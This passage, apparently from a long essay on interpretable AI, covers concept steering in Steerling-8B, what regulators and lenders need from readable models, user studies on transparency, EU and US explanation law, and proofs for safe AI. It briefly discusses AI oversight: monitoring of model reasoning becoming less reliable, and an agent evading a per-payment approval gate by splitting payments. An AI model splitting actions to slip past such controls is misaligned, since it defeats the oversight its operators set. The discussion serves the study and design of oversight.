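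In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84 percent of the original text quality. The effects are clear, but the judge was again a language model, and Nguyen reports no comparison with prompting.

Subtracting a concept from the output lowers the scores of related words, but it also raises the scores of words that the concept had been lowering. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the model became more likely to write "problem" and "breakpoints". They solved this by subtracting only the concept's positive contributions. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies suppression to harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives.

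These experiments show that the concept lists affect what the model writes. They are weaker evidence that the breakdown of an ordinary, unsteered prediction explains that prediction, because steering adds the concept at several layers of the transformer and so changes the hidden computation as well as the final sum.

### The transformer beneath the concepts

The researchers state that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. A reader can see that the concept of landlord and tenant law added 1.8 to the score for "deposit", but 32 ordinary layers determined how active that concept was. If the model detected the concept for a bad reason, a reader couldn't tell from the breakdown. The prototype networks for identifying birds have the same limitation. None of the four measures covers those layers, so the finding that interpretability improves with size applies only to the concept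 layer and what follows it.

Steerling-8B has a tool for tracing a prediction back to the prompt, but it treats the transformer as a black box. It gradually changes the numbers representing a word from those for a blank to those for the actual word, and adds up the effect on the output. The blank is a sensible starting point because the model's training included billions of blanks. The mixtures between a blank and a word are less like its training data, in which each position held either a blank or a word.

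A third tool links each output to training text, but its results are easy to misread. It converts a passage the model generated into a list of numbers and searches an index of all 11 billion training passages for the most similar ones. The technical report is clear that the tool finds text similar to the output, not what caused it. If Steerling-8B writes about rental deposits, the tool may find a web page on the subject, but the model might have written the same thing without being trained on that page. When Guide Labs released the weights, it wrote less carefully of tracing outputs to the training data that "drove" them.

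The index stores representations from a different model, and a small additional network translates between them and Steerling-8B's own. When the researchers searched with passages from the index, the right passage was among the first ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that the passages it finds influenced the model.

A forum post by an outside reader, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. It compares the design to an ordinary diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output. Its author worries that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. The worry is partly justified, because the residual makes the sum come out right whatever the concepts are. But training often removes the residual, and the finished model reportedly performs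 well without it, so the known and unknown concepts together must carry most of the information that the output needs. Neither fact shows how much of that information the *named* concepts carry, or whether it matches their names.

Anyone with suitable hardware can examine this in the released weights, for example by removing only the known concepts and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Repeating the scaling study is harder because the software Guide Labs published with the weights can run the model but doesn't include training code.

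## What overseers of high-stakes systems would gain

Steerling-8B's users can see how much each concept adds to a prediction, but it isn't obvious how someone responsible for such a system should use that information. A regulator, a hospital or a bank's risk department might want to inspect a model before use, correct it, give reasons to the people it affects, or prove limits on its behaviour. Each of these tasks requires a different kind of analyzability. Experiments suggest that seeing how a model works doesn't by itself help people catch its mistakes. European and American laws give some people a right to an explanation, but they don't require the model to be interpretable.

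### What each kind of oversight needs

Overseers can inspect a model before use only if its parts have meanings people can understand and are few enough that someone will read them all. The graphs of the pneumonia model, for example, showed that asthma appeared to protect patients, which no test score would have revealed. Overseers of an opaque model can still test its outputs, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, and can use post-hoc tools on its internals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes one such tool, activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a network into another and may reveal when a clinical model relies too heavily on patients' demographics. But somebody has to suspect a problem before testing for it, whereas a person reading a graph can notice one that nobody suspected.

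Correcting a model also requires parts that are meaningful and have separate effects. If a court deleted the rule about 21- to 23-year-olds from the three-rule list for reoffending, the predictions would change from "yes" to "no" for exactly the people that rule had covered. A developer who retrains a network to remove a fault has to test whether the training changed anything else.

Giving reasons is less demanding, because only the calculation for one person has to be readable. A kernel machine doesn't meet this requirement, but even a very large decision tree does, because each decision follows a single path.

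Proving limits on a model's behaviour requires that people can derive that behaviour mathematically, whether or not they can read the model. Suppose a lender wants a guarantee that its additive model will never approve an applicant with more than five missed payments. The model approves anyone whose total score is above zero, and it has 20 curves with ten steps each, which gives 10²⁰ possible combinations, too many to try. But because the contributions are added together, the highest possible score for such an applicant is the baseline plus the highest value of each curve, counting only the part of the missed-payments curve above five. If more than five missed payments always subtract at least 6 points, and the baseline and the other curves together add at most 5.2, no such applicant can score above −0.8. A computer can prove this by checking only about 200 numbers.

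Researchers can also prove some limits on what neural networks do. In 2017, Katz and colleagues did so for small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, so each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to rule out. Some methods avoid checking most of them, but the work still grows very quickly with the size of the network. An overseer who mainly wants a proof about a small controller may therefore not need a readable model.

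### Experiments on whether people use transparency well

Many arguments for readable models assume that people who can see how a model works will know when to trust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature.

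In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two inputs or eight, shown either with the amounts it used or as a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed among them. For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

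People who saw the amounts in the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had the eight-input black box did, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by accepting the model's price unchanged.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's prices far too high. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so two extra bathrooms added $700,000 even in an apartment with one bedroom. People in the transparent groups could see this figure on their screens. Yet for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those of people who saw a black box. For the other unusual apartment, people without any model made better estimates than people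 with one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got similar results when they scaled the prices down to typical American levels. They suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and two later experiments support this. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, the transparent groups corrected its mistakes better than before. When people saw an on-screen note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the transparent and black-box groups essentially disappeared. Both remedies are easy to implement and would also work with an opaque model.

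The participants were lay people doing a short task for a flat payment of a few dollars, and a doctor or loan officer might take more care. The experiments also tested people using a model case by case, not experts inspecting one before use. An expert with a few hours might well check what the model predicts for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

Teachers also preferred interpretable models without doing noticeably better with them. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (2025) compares models that estimate which skills a student has learned. In a simulation where the models' estimates determined the next task, students mastered skills faster with interpretable models than with a non-interpretable one. When 12 teachers made the decisions instead, they rated the interpretable models as more usable and trustworthy, but their students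 needed about the same number of tasks with either kind. Twelve teachers are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

People seem to benefit more from models they can change. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people could edit the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. About half of the experts' changes corrected errors. The experts made fewer changes over time, which suggests they were learning how the model behaved. Lay people got better at recalling the concepts. But the experts said they gave little weight to the model's predictions, and users had to think of probing the model themselves, which many busy people wouldn't do.

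*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions, and applies this measure to two older experiments, one of which asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. An explanation can help only if it contains information the person lacks. The paper therefore recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss. Before paying for a more readable model, a hospital could similarly test whether its doctors catch more of the model's mistakes when they can read how it works.

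### What European law requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, current as of July 2026, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and human oversight. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems won't be able to explain theirs.

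The article doesn't specify a type of model. *Recital 72*, in the Act's preamble, goes further and calls for users to be able to understand how the system works, but recitals only help to interpret the law and don't create duties. Technical standards may eventually settle how much transparency is enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

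An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the main duties but not the right to an explanation.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for systems in listed uses, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

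*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation might be able to provide these without knowing how its model computed the output.

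The right may have little practical effect yet. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the main duties begin only if their design changes significantly after that date, with an exception for public authorities. Read literally, this exempts nearly every system now making decisions about people. A bank could therefore keep its old opaque credit model and remain exempt after December 2027, but it would probably have to comply in full if it replaced that model with a readable one.

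Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the resulting judgment, Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. One appropriate way might be to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

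The Court of Justice also ruled that merely handing over an algorithm isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling doesn't require an interpretable model, and using one wouldn't be enough to comply with it. A lender that sent every rejected applicant the formula of its additive model would still have failed to explain its decision. A lender with an opaque network can rerun it with a higher income and report that the applicant would have passed with another €200 a month. Unlike many post-hoc explanations, that statement is true of the model actually in use. But it is harder to see how that lender could describe the "principles actually applied", particularly if its only general account of the network comes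 from a surrogate model.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its Regulation B, an American lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Reporting that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

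The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for length of credit history, 20 for debts and 22 for income, while people who only just passed averaged 30, 25 and 20. The applicant falls short by 18 points on credit history and 5 on debts, but not on income, so the main reason is a short credit history.

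That calculation works directly for a points system or an additive model with single-input curves. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method, and different methods can rank the factors differently. The law allows this if the reasons are accurate, but readable models make it much easier to comply and to prove it.

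### Requiring a readable model when accuracy is equal

Rudin went further in her 2018 paper and considered a rule that nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. She argued that if the two models are equally accurate, the public gains nothing from the opacity, while the people affected lose the chance to find mistakes. The company that sells the model may still gain, because customers can't copy a hidden formula.

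Deciding what counts as equal performance would be hard. Suppose two models disagree on 10 percent of cases. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone would typically shift the difference in their accuracy by about one percentage point, and distinguishing a real one-point difference from chance would take about 4,000 cases. A company could also put little effort into tuning the readable model and then report that the model performed worse. A regulator might have to run a public contest, as FICO did.

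The rule would also need a definition of "interpretable". Under a careless definition, a model with 4,456 terms or a Python program with 2,000 lines might qualify, though nobody has managed to read either as a whole. A size limit would exclude both but would be arbitrary.

A repair like the one for asthma can lower a model's accuracy on past data. The rule might therefore let a hospital keep an opaque model that is more dangerous than the repaired one.

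Another objection is that people will game a model they can read. Whether this matters depends on the model's inputs. A lender should be pleased if applicants pay off debt because they learn that it improves their score. The lender has a problem if they learn that opening three store cards also improves it, but dropping that input would be a better fix than hiding it.

Companies might also invest less in models that competitors can copy. I worry about this less for courts and hospitals, where public bodies could pay for the work, than for products that depend on private investment.

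The rule would also apply less often as opaque models improve, because a hospital or bank could freely use a tabular foundation model wherever it was more accurate. Rudin also described a weaker rule, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This avoids the need to define when two models are equally accurate, and it lets a court or hospital decide whether, say, two extra points of accuracy are worth the opacity. It still depends on someone making an honest effort to build the interpretable model.

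### Proofs for general-purpose AI

Nobody has a readable model that performs as well as a frontier language model, so a rule about ties would do nothing for general-purpose AI. Some researchers want to rely on proofs instead. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful AI system could write a program along with a proof that the program meets a specification, and people would run the program only if a simple, trusted checker accepted the proof. The AI system could be completely opaque, because even a superintelligence can't prove something false.

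Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped to turn what networks have learned into programs that people could verify. MIPS, which Tegmark helped develop, does this, but only for some very simple tasks.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a more general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

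Suppose the specification for an insulin pump is that a patient's blood glucose must stay above 70, and in the world model each unit of insulin lowers it by 50. If the patient's level is 180, the verifier can prove that two units are safe, because 180 − 100 = 80. But if the patient has just been for a run and each unit now lowers glucose by 65, two units would bring it down to 50, which is dangerous. The proof is valid, but the world model left out exercise. The specification is faulty too, since a pump that never gave insulin would satisfy it while the patient's glucose rose to harmful levels.

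Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argue that the hard part is matching the symbols in a proof to the world. A proof is only as good as that match, which is already difficult to achieve for one patient's glucose. For a general-purpose assistant, the world model might have to cover biology, markets and how people respond to persuasion, and the specification would have to define harm.

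Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can allow for a range of effects, such as 30 to 80 per unit of insulin, and the verifier can require that a dose be safe across the whole range. This would make the pump more cautious, since it could then prove only one unit safe. Supporters can also start with narrow systems whose physics engineers already understand. That seems a sensible start, but it makes the proposal much closer to ordinary safety engineering than to a guarantee about general-purpose AI.

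Under the framework, people need to understand the world model and the specification well enough to notice that exercise is missing, but they don't need to understand the network that proposes an action.

For now, overseers of general-purpose systems depend heavily on reading what the systems write, including their reasoning. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight.

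### Replacing the whole system or only the decision

A lender could combine an opaque language model, which reads payslips and bank statements, with a short, readable scorecard that makes the decision. The language model would fill in perhaps ten boxes, and a clerk or the applicant could check each one against the documents. An applicant whose income appears as €2,400 instead of €4,200 could point to the mistake. The lender could read, correct and explain the scorecard, and prove limits on how it behaves.

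A readable model helps overseers when people can reduce a decision to a few meaningful variables. It helps less when the important information is in the wording of a letter or the texture of a scan, because the decision then depends mostly on the opaque part of the system that processes the letter or scan. For example, if a network turns a scan into a single "suspicion of cancer" score and a readable rule refers everyone above 0.7, overseers who read the rule learn almost nothing about why a patient was referred.

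For AI agents, which carry out long series of actions, a readable part could act as a gate. A company might let an agent pay invoices but require human approval for any payment above €1,000. Engineers can prove that the gate blocks a payment of €1,001. The agent could still make eleven payments of €900, so the company would also need a limit on the total, and perhaps on new recipients. Each rule is easy to check, but the list of rules, like the insulin pump's specification, can be incomplete. The narrow sparse models that Gao and colleagues proposed for behaviours such as deception would also be a partial measure. They would help researchers study the opaque model but would not control it.

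Replacing a whole general-purpose system would give overseers much more, but at present it would cost far too much. A question that costs one cent to answer with an ordinary transformer would cost between one and ten dollars with an equally capable weight-sparse one. Steerling-8B is much cheaper to run, but only its last step is readable. Open Philanthropy's doubts about whether such research is tractable seem reasonable for whole systems, but they apply much less to loan decisions, where readable models already work.

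The choice of model also affects lenders and applicants differently. If a readable credit model is one percentage point less accurate, a lender with 100,000 applicants makes 1,000 more wrong decisions. Some are loans that people don't repay, on which the lender loses money, and others are refusals of people who would have repaid. With an opaque model, the lender gets most of the benefit of the extra accuracy, while applicants suffer much of the harm from mistakes that nobody can find. Lenders therefore have less reason to choose readable models than the public might want, which is a reason to at least make them report the difference in accuracy.

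In a hospital, a less accurate model harms some patients, and a hidden fault in a model harms others. Test scores usually reflect only the first kind of harm, so a hospital that compares only the scores will tend to choose the opaque model too often.

With general-purpose AI, the first developer to adopt more analyzable models would bear much of the cost. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that models must not become harder to scrutinize as they become more capable. If only one company followed this principle, it would have to charge more for a weaker product, and many of its customers would switch to competitors whose models were no easier to oversee than before.
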